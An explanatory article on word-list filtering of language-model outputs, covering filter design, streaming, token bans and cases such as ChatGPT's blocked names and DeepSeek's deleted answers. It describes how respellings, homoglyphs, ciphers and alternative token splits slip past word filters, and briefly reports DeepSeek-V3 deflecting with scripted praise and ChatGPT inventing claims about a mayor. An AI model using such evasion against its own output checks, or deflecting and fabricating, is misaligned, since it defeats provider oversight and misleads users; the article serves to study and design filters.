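# Syntactic censorship of language model outputs: filtering by surface form, and why misspellings defeat word filters

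## Judging a text by its form or by its content

Syntactic censorship controls what a language model shows its users. A program reads the model's output as a string, or sequence of characters, and decides from the string alone whether to show it. In the most common version, the program blocks any output that contains a word from a list of forbidden words. Semantic censorship instead allows or blocks an output based on what it means or conveys.

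A text can satisfy a rule about its form while breaking a rule about its content, and vice versa. "Do not print the word 'heck'" is a syntactic rule, and "do not swear" is a semantic one. Swearing with the spelling "h3ck" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. A chemistry answer about the Heck reaction, named after the chemist Richard Heck, breaks the first rule but not the second, at least if the program ignores capitalization.

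"Censorship" usually brings to mind a government using the law to restrict what people may publish or read. In research on language models, it mostly refers to a provider's control over the text its own system produces. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) defines it as the deliberate restriction, modification or suppression of some of a model's outputs, and *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) uses the term without implying a value judgment on any particular restriction. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek, lists both government regulation and safety measures as causes of refusals and evasive answers, so a provider's filter may in practice carry out a state's order. *R1dacted* (2025) looks for restrictions specific to DeepSeek's R1 by comparing it with other companies' models. Nearly all models refuse to help with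 breaking into computers, but a topic that R1 avoids and the others discuss suggests one firm's policy. The labels "syntactic" and "semantic" describe a filter's method, whatever its motive, and a word list works the same way whether it contains swear words or the names of dissidents.

### From tokens to a displayed answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a character that the model handles as a single unit. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities therefore depend on both the user's prompt and the model's own earlier output (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

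Nothing in that loop checks the finished answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but training only makes refusals more likely, and the model can still fail to refuse. Providers therefore often place a second program between the model and the user. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for such programs, tests output filters on cases where the model has failed to refuse and a separate classifier has to catch the result.

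The filter does not receive the word as a reader sees it. Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode, the standard for digital text, assigns each character a number of its own, its code point. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) with the prefix "U+". Four spellings that an English reader would take for the same word look like this in storage:

| Written form | Code points |
|---|---|
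| heck | U+0068 U+0065 U+0063 U+006B |
| Heck | U+0048 U+0065 U+0063 U+006B |
| h3ck | U+0068 U+0033 U+0063 U+006B |
| hеck, with a Cyrillic "е" | U+0068 U+0435 U+0063 U+006B |

A program that compares code points finds four different strings here. The first and the last look alike because the font determines each character's shape on the screen, called a glyph, and fonts often draw different characters alike. The Unicode Standard's *General Structure* notes that a reader can hardly tell the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek "o" apart in most fonts, yet the standard keeps them separate because they belong to three scripts.

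Tokens are another way to divide a text. In *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe byte-pair encoding, the usual method of building a token vocabulary. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats. After tens of thousands of merges, most English words have their own token, while rare strings are split into several. Small differences in form change the split. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" after a space is one token, but "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". Depending on the tokenizer, a common word like "heck" may well be a single token and "h3ck" several. This hardly matters for a filter that works on finished text, since the program can turn the tokens back into characters before searching.

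### The permitted set

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave the arrangement a formal definition. Let Σ be the alphabet of tokens and Σ* the set of all strings that one can build from it. The provider's rules pick out a permitted set P within Σ*. The filter is then a function f:

f(x) = x, if x is in P

f(x) = x′, otherwise, where x′ is also in P

The filter leaves a permitted output unchanged and replaces any other. The paper's example of a replacement is "I am unable to answer". Under the rule against "heck", the permitted set P is the infinite set of all strings that don't contain the word. "Oh heck, we missed the train" is not in P, so the user sees "I am unable to answer" instead.

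The replacement x′ must itself be in P, a condition that is easy to overlook. A provider who chose the replacement "I cannot say heck" would violate it. When the condition holds, every output of the filter is permitted, and running the filter a second time changes nothing. If a user still reads something the provider wanted to withhold, either the provider defined P incorrectly or the program failed to identify which strings belong to it. A pattern check can quickly decide membership when P depends on form, but when P depends on meaning, it may be impossible to write a program that computes f.

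The definition covers inputs as well as outputs, and a provider may set a different P for each. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the version revised for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), restricts the term "censorship" to mechanisms outside the model. This separates it from alignment, the effort to make the model itself behave acceptably. But *Steering the CensorShip* counts refusals that a model learned in training as censorship.

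Both versions give an example of each kind of rule. In 2023, the semantic example forbids instructions for illegal activities, and the syntactic one forbids ethnic slurs "from a provided set". In 2024, the semantic example covers harmful activities, and the syntactic one forbids "any ethnic slurs", with no mention of a set. The 2023 wording is better because a program can check an output against a list without interpreting it. If there is no list, somebody has to decide what counts as a slur, and since some words are slurs in one sentence and ordinary nouns in another, the rule starts to depend on meaning.

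The paper's argument also changed. The 2023 version argued that censorship should be treated as a problem of computer security rather than machine learning, and Shumailov (2023) made this case to a general audience that December in *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* By 2024 the paper had a new title and called for new definitions of censorship. Its abstract presented syntactic censorship as a first attempt at methods that can give guarantees, an idea absent from the 2023 abstract. Theoretical work on filters has continued, for instance in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

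### What a rewriting does to the verdict

Glukhov and colleagues make the distinction between form and content precise with a property they call the invariance of semantic censorship. Let g be a bijection on strings, that is, a reversible one-to-one rewriting. Their example is a cipher that replaces each letter with another and never uses the same substitute for two different letters. If a semantic filter rejects a string x, it must also reject g(x), provided that the user who receives the text knows how to reverse g, because that user gets the same content either way.

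Let g swap "heck" and "h3ck" wherever either occurs and change nothing else. Applying g twice restores the original text, so g is its own inverse. It turns "Oh heck, we missed the train" into "Oh h3ck, we missed the train". An English reader undoes the change without instructions and without noticing. Under the rule "do not swear", the two sentences must therefore get the same verdict, and a filter that blocks only the first makes a mistake. The same filter is correct under the rule "do not print 'heck'", because the first sentence is outside P and the second is inside it. Glukhov and colleagues note that, for profanity in general, a transformation may remove the profane string and so make the output permissible.

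Rewriting a text may or may not change the verdict of a syntactic rule. A syntactic rule that limits outputs to 500 characters gives the same verdict when a digit replaces a letter. A word list that ignores capitals treats "HECK" and "heck" alike, and a provider can add "h3ck" to the list as well. Each rule withstands the rewritings its designer had in mind, whereas a semantic rule has to withstand every rewriting that the reader can reverse.

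Moving each letter of "heck" one place along the alphabet gives "ifdl", which is meaningless to most people but a mild swear word to anyone who knows the trick. A semantic judgment of "ifdl" therefore depends on who is reading, and a filter has no direct access to what the reader knows. Glukhov and colleagues use this gap to prove that, under strong assumptions about the model and the user, the only semantic output filters that can work are those that permit everything or nothing. A syntactic judgment of "ifdl" depends only on its four letters, so it is the same for every reader and anyone can check it.

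Content can also survive rewording that no cipher describes. In the parlour game Taboo, a player has to convey a word without saying it or certain related words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had language models play under a ban that also covered inflected and derived forms of the forbidden words, so the models had to use synonyms and roundabout descriptions. Similarly, a list that bans "heck" would let through "Good grief, we missed the train", so it would fail a provider that wanted to keep exasperation out of its product.

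### Word lists and allow-lists

A provider can specify P by form with either a word list or an allow-list. A word list specifies what an output may not contain, and P is everything else. An allow-list specifies the approved outputs, either one by one or through a grammar that generates them, and P is only those. An allow-list therefore blocks a string that nobody foresaw, while a word list lets it through.

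"H3ck" is such a string. A provider that blocks only "heck" will let "h3ck" through, and if it then blocks "h3ck" too, the next variant will get through. An allow-list of fifty approved replies to train passengers blocks every respelling of "heck" that isn't already in one of those replies, but it also blocks nearly all harmless sentences. Glukhov and colleagues accept this drawback in their proposal, prompt templates, which confine the model to approved sentence patterns with slots for names, dates and the like. Software for this kind of restriction already exists. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes tools that make a model's output follow a set pattern or make the model choose among predefined options.

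### Counting a filter's mistakes

Missed text is text that the provider's policy forbids but the filter lets through. Over-blocking is the opposite error, where the filter blocks text that the policy was never meant to forbid. Both are errors relative to what the filter is intended to do. A word-list filter that runs correctly never breaks its literal rule, so someone has to read the outputs and label them by content to count these errors.

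Suppose that a provider wants no swearing, blocks every output containing "heck" in capitals or small letters, and has people label 1,000 outputs. The figures are invented:

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains swearing | 40 | 10 (missed text) | 50 |
| Output is harmless | 20 (over-blocking) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The ten missed outputs might contain "h3ck" or a swear word that is not on the list. The twenty harmless ones might be about the Heck reaction or people with that surname. If the program also looks for the four letters inside longer words, the harmless outputs might just contain "check".

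Recall is the share of forbidden outputs that the filter blocks, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked outputs that the policy forbids, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The filter makes the correct decision for 97% of outputs, only two points more than the 95% that a filter that blocked nothing would score.

Increasing recall often reduces precision. For example, the provider might extend the rule to catch unusual spellings. If the new version catches eight of the ten missed outputs but also blocks 40 more harmless ones, recall rises to 96% and precision falls to 44%. An allow-list is near the extreme of this trade-off. One that lets through 300 of the harmless outputs and none of the others has a recall of 100% and a precision of 7%, since 650 of the 700 outputs it blocks are harmless.

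Precision also depends on how common the forbidden text is. If only five outputs in 1,000 contain swearing, the original filter, with the same word list and error rates, blocks four of them along with about 21 harmless outputs, and its precision drops from 67% to 16%. A provider whose model rarely swears should therefore expect most of what such a filter blocks to be harmless.

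## How word-list filters check an output, and where they are used

A word-list filter prepares the model's output for comparison, searches it for the listed words and acts on any match. Each step can be implemented in different ways, so two filters with the same list can produce different results for the same sentence.

### From finished text to a match

A filter usually begins by converting the text to lower case, so that the entry "heck" also covers "Heck" and "HECK". The conversion depends on the program's language setting. Under Turkish rules, a capital "I" becomes a dotless "ı", so "IDIOT" becomes "ıdıot", which does not match the entry "idiot".

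The program may then split the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks. "Oh heck, we missed the train" gives six words, and the program looks up each one in the list. If the list is stored in a hash table, which computes an entry's location from its letters, a lookup takes about as long with ten thousand entries as with ten. To catch two-word phrases, the program must also look up every pair of neighbouring words. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the program has to guess where each word ends, unless it searches the unsplit text for the listed words instead.

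Whole-word matching finds "heck" only when it stands alone, while substring matching also finds it inside other words. A regular expression, a formula describing a set of strings, allows finer distinctions. For example, `\bheck(ing)?\b` matches "heck" and "hecking" as whole words, because `\b` marks the edge of a word and `(ing)?` marks an optional ending.

| Text | Whole word "heck" | Substring "heck" | Pattern `\bheck(ing)?\b` |
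|---|---|---|---|
| what the heck | match | match | match |
| a hecking good train | no match | match | match |
| check the timetable | no match | match | no match |
| a heckler on the train | no match | match | no match |

Chatbots often format their answers in Markdown, where underscores around a word make it italic. The raw output `_heck_` appears on the screen as an italic "heck", but the pattern above does not match it. Most regular-expression software treats the underscore as a letter, so it finds no word edge between the underscore and the "h". A filter that runs on the raw text needs a rule for these underscores.

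When the program finds a match, it can mask the word ("Oh ****, we missed the train"), substitute another ("Oh gosh, we missed the train") or replace the whole answer with a fixed refusal. It can also stop the answer at that point, leaving the user with a fragment, or remove text already on the screen.

Deleting a banned word can leave a text that is still outside the permitted set. If a filter deletes "heck" from "hheckeck", the remaining letters form "heck". A program that deletes words therefore has to repeat the search until it finds no banned words.

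### Searching for the whole list at once

The obvious way to search for substrings is to try each entry at every position in the text. With a list of 10,000 entries and an answer of 2,000 characters, that takes 20 million attempts. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick of Bell Labs published a much faster method in 1975. Corasick had written a program that searched tapes of government publications one keyword at a time, and one bibliographer's search cost more than $600 in computer charges. With the new algorithm, the same search cost $25. The original version of `fgrep`, a Unix command that searches files for fixed strings, also used the algorithm.

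The algorithm prepares the list once, in advance. For the entries "heck", "cheat" and "darn", it creates one state for every beginning of an entry: "h", "he", "hec" and "heck", then "c", "ch", "che" and so on. With an empty starting state, this makes fourteen. As the algorithm reads a text, its current state is the longest of these beginnings that matches the end of what it has read so far. After "Oh he", the state is "he".

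Each state also has a fallback link, which the filter follows when the next character does not continue the entry. The link leads to the longest other state that the current state ends with. The state "che" ends with "he", which is the beginning of "heck", so its link leads to "he". Similarly, "ch" links to "h" and "hec" links to "c". All the other links in this example lead to the empty state.

The word "check" shows why the links matter:

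| Character read | What the program does | New state |
|---|---|---|
| c | starts a possible "cheat" | c |
| h | continues it | ch |
| e | continues it | che |
| c | finds no entry that begins "chec", falls back to "he", continues from there | hec |
| k | completes an entry and reports a match | heck |

The fourth character of "check" rules out "cheat". A simpler program would return to the second letter and start reading again. The fallback link instead leads to the state "he", which already records the last two letters before the mismatch, so the program never reads a character twice.

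The program has found "heck" inside a harmless word. If the provider wants to match only whole words, the program looks at the characters on either side of the match. Here a "c" comes before "heck", so the program discards the match.

The running time is O(n + m + z), meaning that it grows in proportion to the sum of the text's length n, the total length of all the entries m, and the number of matches z. Reading a character lengthens the state by at most one letter, and every fallback shortens it by at least one, so there can be no more fallbacks than characters. The search therefore takes at most 2n moves, or 4,000 for the answer of 2,000 characters, plus the time to report matches. The number of entries affects preparation time and memory use, but hardly affects search time.

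Regular expressions have less predictable running times. Some software compiles a pattern into a similar set of states and also runs in linear time. Other software tries the alternatives one after another, which can take exponentially long for some combinations of pattern and text.

### Text that appears while the model is writing

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, a few characters at a time. Text that so far reads "Oh he" could become "Oh hello" or "Oh heck". If "heck" is forbidden and the filter shows the "he" at once, the user may see half of the forbidden word before the filter can act.

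Let L be the length in characters of the longest entry. An unfinished match has at most L − 1 characters, so everything before the last L − 1 characters of the text is safe to show. A filter that holds back those last L − 1 characters, and releases them as more text arrives or the answer ends, never displays any part of a listed string. If the list contains only "heck", "cheat" and "darn", L is 5 and the filter holds back at most four characters.

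The filter can often hold back fewer characters, because the current Aho–Corasick state is exactly the part of the text that could still grow into a match. After "Oh he" the state is "he", so the filter withholds two characters. If the next letter is "l", the state becomes empty and the filter releases "hel". With whole-word matching, the filter has to hold all L characters of a complete "heck" until it has read the next character, because the word may still turn into "heckler".

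The delay is small for an ordinary list. If the longest phrase has 41 characters, the filter withholds at most 40. A model that writes 50 tokens a second, each about four characters long, produces 40 characters in a fifth of a second.

Holding text back works only if there is a limit on how long a match can be. The regular expression `heck.*train` has no such limit, because it matches whenever "train" follows "heck" on the same line, however much text lies between them. A learned classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to judge whether a text is acceptable, may need several sentences before its result is useful. The provider must then choose between making the user wait and showing text it may later retract. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for companies that build on models hosted by Amazon, offers both options. In synchronous mode, the service checks each portion of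 the answer before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text immediately and checks it in the background, so a user may briefly see something the company wanted to block.

### Lists that outsiders have found

Companies rarely publish their word lists, but outsiders have recovered lists from two products. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), found one in GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list had 1,170 entries and applied to both what users typed and what Copilot wrote. Besides offensive terms, it contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

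GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes that a mathematical function computes from each word, so that it could ship the list without printing slurs in its software. The program hashes every word in a text and compares the results with the stored codes. Hashing hides the words only weakly, because anyone can run a dictionary through the same function and see which words match. It also limits the filter to exact matches, because similar strings such as "heck" and "h3ck" have unrelated hashes.

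Users have since complained about similar behaviour. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub, a developer in the fashion industry objected that age and gender are ordinary, apolitical categories there. Participants suspected a list of banned words, but they inferred it from how the assistant behaved. It is not publicly known whether Copilot still uses the list from 2021.

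In 2025, a developer published decrypted safety files from Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for phones and computers. The files contained phrases and patterns for particular features and regions. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one reader compared the American and Danish lists for suggested email replies. Both banned phrases such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant", which were translated in the Danish list. The reader had expected the Danish list to contain words that are sensitive in Denmark, and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid attention from American media. That conclusion is a guess, but the translated entries suggest that Apple started with an American list.

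On the forum Hacker News, the user trebligdivad noticed many entries about death next to rules for capitalising Apple's brands correctly. Another user could not find "unalive", a common online substitute for words about suicide and killing. Others called such filtering "performative" because everyone understands the substitute and users invent new ones faster than a company can list them.

Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes in more general terms the guardrails against harmful input and output built into the software that lets app developers use Apple's model. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reports that guardrails in iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system, blocked a harmless sporting name. The behaviour alone does not show whether a word list or a classifier caused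 the block. In another thread on Apple's forum, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a reply apparently from Apple staff said that the company was working to reduce false positives, and pointed developers to a setting that turns the guardrails off for tasks such as summarising news articles.

### Filters known from their behaviour

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the app displayed the error "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, so the user had to open a new one. A reporter got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, in tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, listed those three names and three others, Brian Hood,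 David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Several of these people had reason to object to what ChatGPT might produce about them. ChatGPT had invented damaging claims about Hood, an Australian mayor, and Willison notes that Hood and OpenAI settled out of court. Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority.

Willison also reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which lets developers send requests to the model from their own programs. The model could therefore write the names, and something in the consumer app was blocking them. OpenAI partly confirmed this. Mind Matters quotes a report in which the company said its internal privacy tools had flagged Mayer's name, and the AI Incident Database (2024) records that OpenAI called the block a glitch. OpenAI did not explain how the tool compared text, though an exact match on the full name would fit what users saw.

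The company removed the block on Mayer's name within days. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* reported the fix and said the cause was still unclear. It is less certain whether the other five names stayed blocked.

DeepSeek's app deletes some answers after displaying them. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested it for the German broadcaster DW in January 2025. When asked in English about the camps in Xinjiang, the app wrote a detailed 677-word answer, then deleted it about two seconds later and showed "Let's talk about something else". It deleted answers about Tibet and China's Covid policy in the same way. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, it stopped almost as soon as it had begun to answer.

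In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF), testers asked DeepSeek in Chinese to list China's Nobel laureates. The names of several scientists appeared, but the whole text vanished as the name of the dissident Liu Xiaobo began to appear. A comparison of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also disappeared, which RSF attributed to the mention of Xi. DeepSeek did not answer RSF's questions about moderation.

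A language model can only add tokens to a text, so a separate program must have removed the answer from the screen. It is harder to say whether that program uses a word list. The Nobel case looks like a keyword match, but "Liu" is such a common surname that it can hardly be an entry by itself, so the check may have been running slightly ahead of the display. The Xinjiang answer fits a word list less well, because it contained terms such as "mass detention", and a filter that searched for such terms during writing would probably have acted before the answer was complete. The app may instead have checked the finished text, perhaps with a classifier. Li also found that questions without the president's name sometimes received an answer, which suggests that particular words matter in at least some cases.

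Other omissions come from the models themselves. *R1dacted* sent 10,030 sensitive prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1. The model answered 1,296 of them with template-like praise of China that did not address the question, and it refused 48 outright. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested R1 on the 99 topics with the most articles in a collection of texts censored in China. For nearly all of these topics, sensitive keywords were more common in R1's visible reasoning than in its final answer. Either training or a filter between the two stages could explain the difference. Either way, a word list would have produced fewer matches on the final answer than on the reasoning.

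*The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports that the withdrawals continue. On 17 November 2026 the lab asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China, and twice text appeared on the screen and then vanished. One of its questions to DeepSeek, written in Spanish, was whether social networks in China, such as Weibo, remove feminist content and users. The lab saved the model's visible reasoning a few seconds later. By then DeepSeek had found 29 search results and opened five pages, including reports about platforms closing accounts for "inciting gender antagonism".

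### Lists as a product feature

Cloud companies sell word filters that customers configure themselves. A business that uses Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can enter its own words and phrases, switch on a ready-made profanity list and write the message that users see when the filter blocks something. Microsoft offers custom blocklists for models on its Azure cloud, which can match regular expressions as well as exact terms. A bank might use such a list to keep a competitor's name out of its chatbot's answers. We know how these filters work because customers have to know it to use them.

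Developers also apply word lists to training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used one to find documents about dangerous biology. The researchers had a language model extract specialised keywords from 15,231 scientific papers, then check whether each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own, which left 6,178 terms. Because some of these terms are common throughout biology, the researchers also compared how often each one appeared in the risky papers and in general biology papers. A provider could build an output filter in the same way, but a wrong match would then deny a user an answer instead of removing one document among many from the training data.

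### Keyword libraries in Chinese standards

China has a national standard that specifies how large a keyword list should be. The version in force, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory. A commercial catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology*, still listed it as valid in March 2026. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

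The standard describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries that covers 17 kinds of risk. Eight are what it calls violations of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the remaining 7,500. The standard does not supply the keywords, so each provider compiles its own list and should update it at least once a week.

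These figures appear in an appendix headed "for reference", as part of a method for assessing safety. The predecessor document of February 2024, which CSET also translated, gave the same figures in its main text, but with the word "should". Under that document, provisions with "should" were recommendations and did not affect the overall result of an assessment.

The main text of the current standard requires keywords or similar tools in several places. Providers must filter all training data, and keywords are one of the named methods. They must use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to screen what users type, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. The 2024 document set the threshold for suspension at three consecutive entries or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the provider choose and announce a number. For models that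 run on a user's device, the provider must review generated text with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and update the libraries regularly when the device is online.

A long word list does not help a provider pass the standard's main test of outputs. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be free of the listed risks, but the standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output before any further processing, so a filter applied afterwards cannot raise the score. In another test, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions, which must cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A model that refused every question containing a sensitive word would probably fail this test.

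DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped to draft the standard, but CSET questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies. According to Digital Policy Alert, a September 2025 guide on responding to security incidents at AI services also includes maintaining keyword libraries among its technical measures.

### The case for word lists

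The simplest reason to use a word list is that it is fast and cheap to run. An ordinary processor can search an answer for ten thousand phrases in well under a thousandth of a second. A learned classifier requires running a second model on every output, which takes money and time at the scale of a public chatbot. A provider can also change a list within minutes. If a court orders a company to keep a person's name out of its product, an engineer can add the name the same day, while retraining the model would take longer and might not work.

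Word lists are also predictable, because the same string gets the same result every time. A provider can test a new entry on a million old outputs and see exactly which ones it would have blocked. When a user complains, the provider can point to the entry responsible. A classifier gives a score, and even its developers may find it hard to explain why one sentence scored higher than another.

An outsider with the list can check it as well. Readers of Apple's files could criticise individual entries and notice that "unalive" was missing, without testing the model. Critics of Copilot could object to specific entries, such as "Palestine" and "liberal". Secrecy removes much of this benefit. Users of ChatGPT and DeepSeek had to find the limits by trial and error, and still could not tell which method produced them.

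A word-list filter is also certain to catch the exact strings on its list, whatever the prompt or model, because it doesn't depend on how the model came to write the text. Nobody can prove that a model that has learned to avoid a word will always avoid it. But the filter can catch only text that passes through it. For example, ChatGPT's app would not display the six names, while the API returned them.

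How useful a word filter is depends on what the provider wants to prevent. The critics on Hacker News have a strong point if the aim is to stop people from discussing suicide, since "unalive" conveys the same thing. Their objection does not apply to Apple's rules on brand names, because Apple cares about the spelling itself, and a program that compares characters can enforce those rules completely.

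## Banning words while the model is writing

A provider that runs the model can intervene before the text is finished. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which determines the token's probability of coming next. The provider's software can change these scores before it picks a token. The user then gets a complete answer without the forbidden word, instead of asterisks or a refusal.

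### Setting a score to minus infinity

Researchers call the scores logits. A logit can be any number, and the software converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. To ban a token, the software sets its score to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the token's probability becomes zero, and the probabilities of the other tokens rise to make up the difference.

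Suppose that the text so far is "Oh" and that the vocabulary has only three tokens. The scores are invented:

| Next token | Score | Probability | Score with ban | Probability with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " heck" | 3 | 67% | −∞ | 0% |
| " dear" | 2 | 24% | 2 | 73% |
| " no" | 1 | 9% | 1 | 27% |

"Dear" is about 2.7 times as likely as "no" both before and after the ban. The software does not look for a word with the same meaning as "heck", so the replacement can change what the sentence means. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the manual for a widely used software library, gives an example using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model completes "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess". With "mess" banned, it writes "bit of a surprise", which is just as fluent but no longer means the cake turned out badly.

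### One word, many tokens

The software bans tokens, and a word the provider wants to ban can correspond to many of them. GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token. "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space, according to the documentation of MindFormers, another software library. In lower case, the two forms are tokens 31373 and 23748. A provider that wants to ban the greeting has to ban all four, and "HELLO" too. The ban on "mess" works only because the example code tokenizes the word with a leading space.

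A model can also build a word from smaller pieces. GPT-2's vocabulary contains every single letter as well as the pairs "he" and "ck", so the model has at least four ways to write "heck" in pieces:

| Pieces | GPT-2 token numbers |
|---|---|
| he + ck | 258, 694 |
| he + c + k | 258, 66, 74 |
| h + e + ck | 71, 68, 694 |
| h + e + c + k | 71, 68, 66, 74 |

All four splits look the same on the screen. A tokenizer normally splits a written form the same way every time, so the training text contains one split and the model rarely writes the others. But banning the usual split makes the others more likely, because the word is still a likely continuation and the model can no longer write it the usual way.

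The provider could also ban the pieces, but harmless words contain them too. If the ban covers "he" both with and without a leading space, the model can no longer write the pronoun "he" in the normal way.

### Advance bans, sequence bans and backtracking

The simplest method is to list the forbidden tokens before the model starts and keep their scores at minus infinity throughout. *Don't Say It!*, the study of models playing Taboo, tested a thorough version. The researchers found each forbidden word's stem and dictionary form, then banned every token that begins with either form and every token that either form begins with. For "heck", this rule would ban "heck" and "heckler", but also "h" and "he". It blocks all four splits in the table because the model has no token left to start the word with.

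The rule also bans many harmless tokens. One Taboo card had the target word "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria". The program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words, so it banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles, and unrelated words such as "larghezza" ("width"), which starts with "la". The program banned an average of 469 tokens per card, under 0.2% of the 262,145-token vocabulary, but banning a few very common words can matter more than banning hundreds of rare ones.

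A more selective design bans token sequences. The *logits process* code in vLLM, a program for running language models, lets the model write every token of a forbidden sequence except the last. If the sequence is "he" + "ck", it sets the score of "ck" to minus infinity only when the previous token is "he". The model can still write "he", "hello" and "back".

The code bans only the split that the tokenizer produces for the forbidden word, so a ban on "he" + "ck" does not stop "he" + "c" + "k". It also bans the form with a leading space only if that form has the same number of tokens as the form without one. If a tokenizer splits "heck" into two tokens but has a single token for " heck", the code bans only the two-token form, which is useful mainly at the start of a text, and the model can still write "what the heck". Capitalised forms need their own entries. The code doesn't check where words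 begin and end, so a ban on "he" + "ck" also affects "heckler" if the tokenizer builds that word from the same two pieces.

Backtracking avoids most of these problems by comparing words instead of tokens. If the model completes a forbidden word, the software deletes it, bans its first token at that position only, and lets the model choose again. After "Oh", the model might write " heck" as one token. The software deletes it and bans that token there. If the model then builds the word from " he" and "ck", the software deletes it again and bans " he" there too. Each attempt rules out one way of starting the word, but the pronoun "he" remains available everywhere else.

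Deleting text takes extra computation because the model has to rewrite it. A chatbot must also hold back each word until the software has checked it, as a filter on streamed text does.

Backtracking can handle whole phrases and patterns as well. *Antislop* (2025) used it to remove clichés of machine-written prose, such as "tapestry" and "voice barely above a whisper". The paper notes that simple token bans act on the first token of a forbidden phrase and so often block harmless text. A ban on this phrase that acted on its first token would stop the model from writing "voice" at all. The *Antislop* software instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back, and lowers the probability of the first token:

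p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The provider sets the strength s between 0 and 1. Before the software rescales the probabilities, s = 0.1 makes the token ten times less likely, and s = 1 makes it ten billion times less likely. If the model picks the same token again, the software keeps the phrase to avoid an endless loop. This method works for a cliché that is occasionally the right phrase, but not for a name that must never appear.

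### An early test on GPT-2

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a word ban reduces offensive text from GPT-2, a model with no training in refusing requests or being polite. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had GPT-2 write 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates the probability that a comment is "toxic", meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. A continuation counted as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

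Their word filter was a sequence ban. It used a public list of profanity, slurs and swear words, converted each entry into tokens, and set the score of any token that would complete an entry to minus infinity. The researchers compared it with other methods, including further training on about 150,000 documents with very low toxicity scores. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one continuation was toxic:

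| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 33% | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 27% | 81% | 43% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 59% | 23% |
| Steering with a toxicity classifier | 5% | 49% | 17% |

The word filter reduced each figure by only five to seven percentage points, while further training reduced them much more. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, is harder to compare because it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. The researchers therefore generated only ten continuations per prompt, which left fewer chances for a toxic one to appear.

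Toxic text probably remained mainly because a text can be hostile without containing a listed word. One continuation, "time for both of them to be stabbed!", had a toxicity score of 0.61 but contains no swear word. Another method in the study produced it, which raised the scores of tokens associated with non-toxic text, but a ban on swear words would have allowed it too. Unusual token splits may also have allowed some listed words to appear. Gehman and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed.

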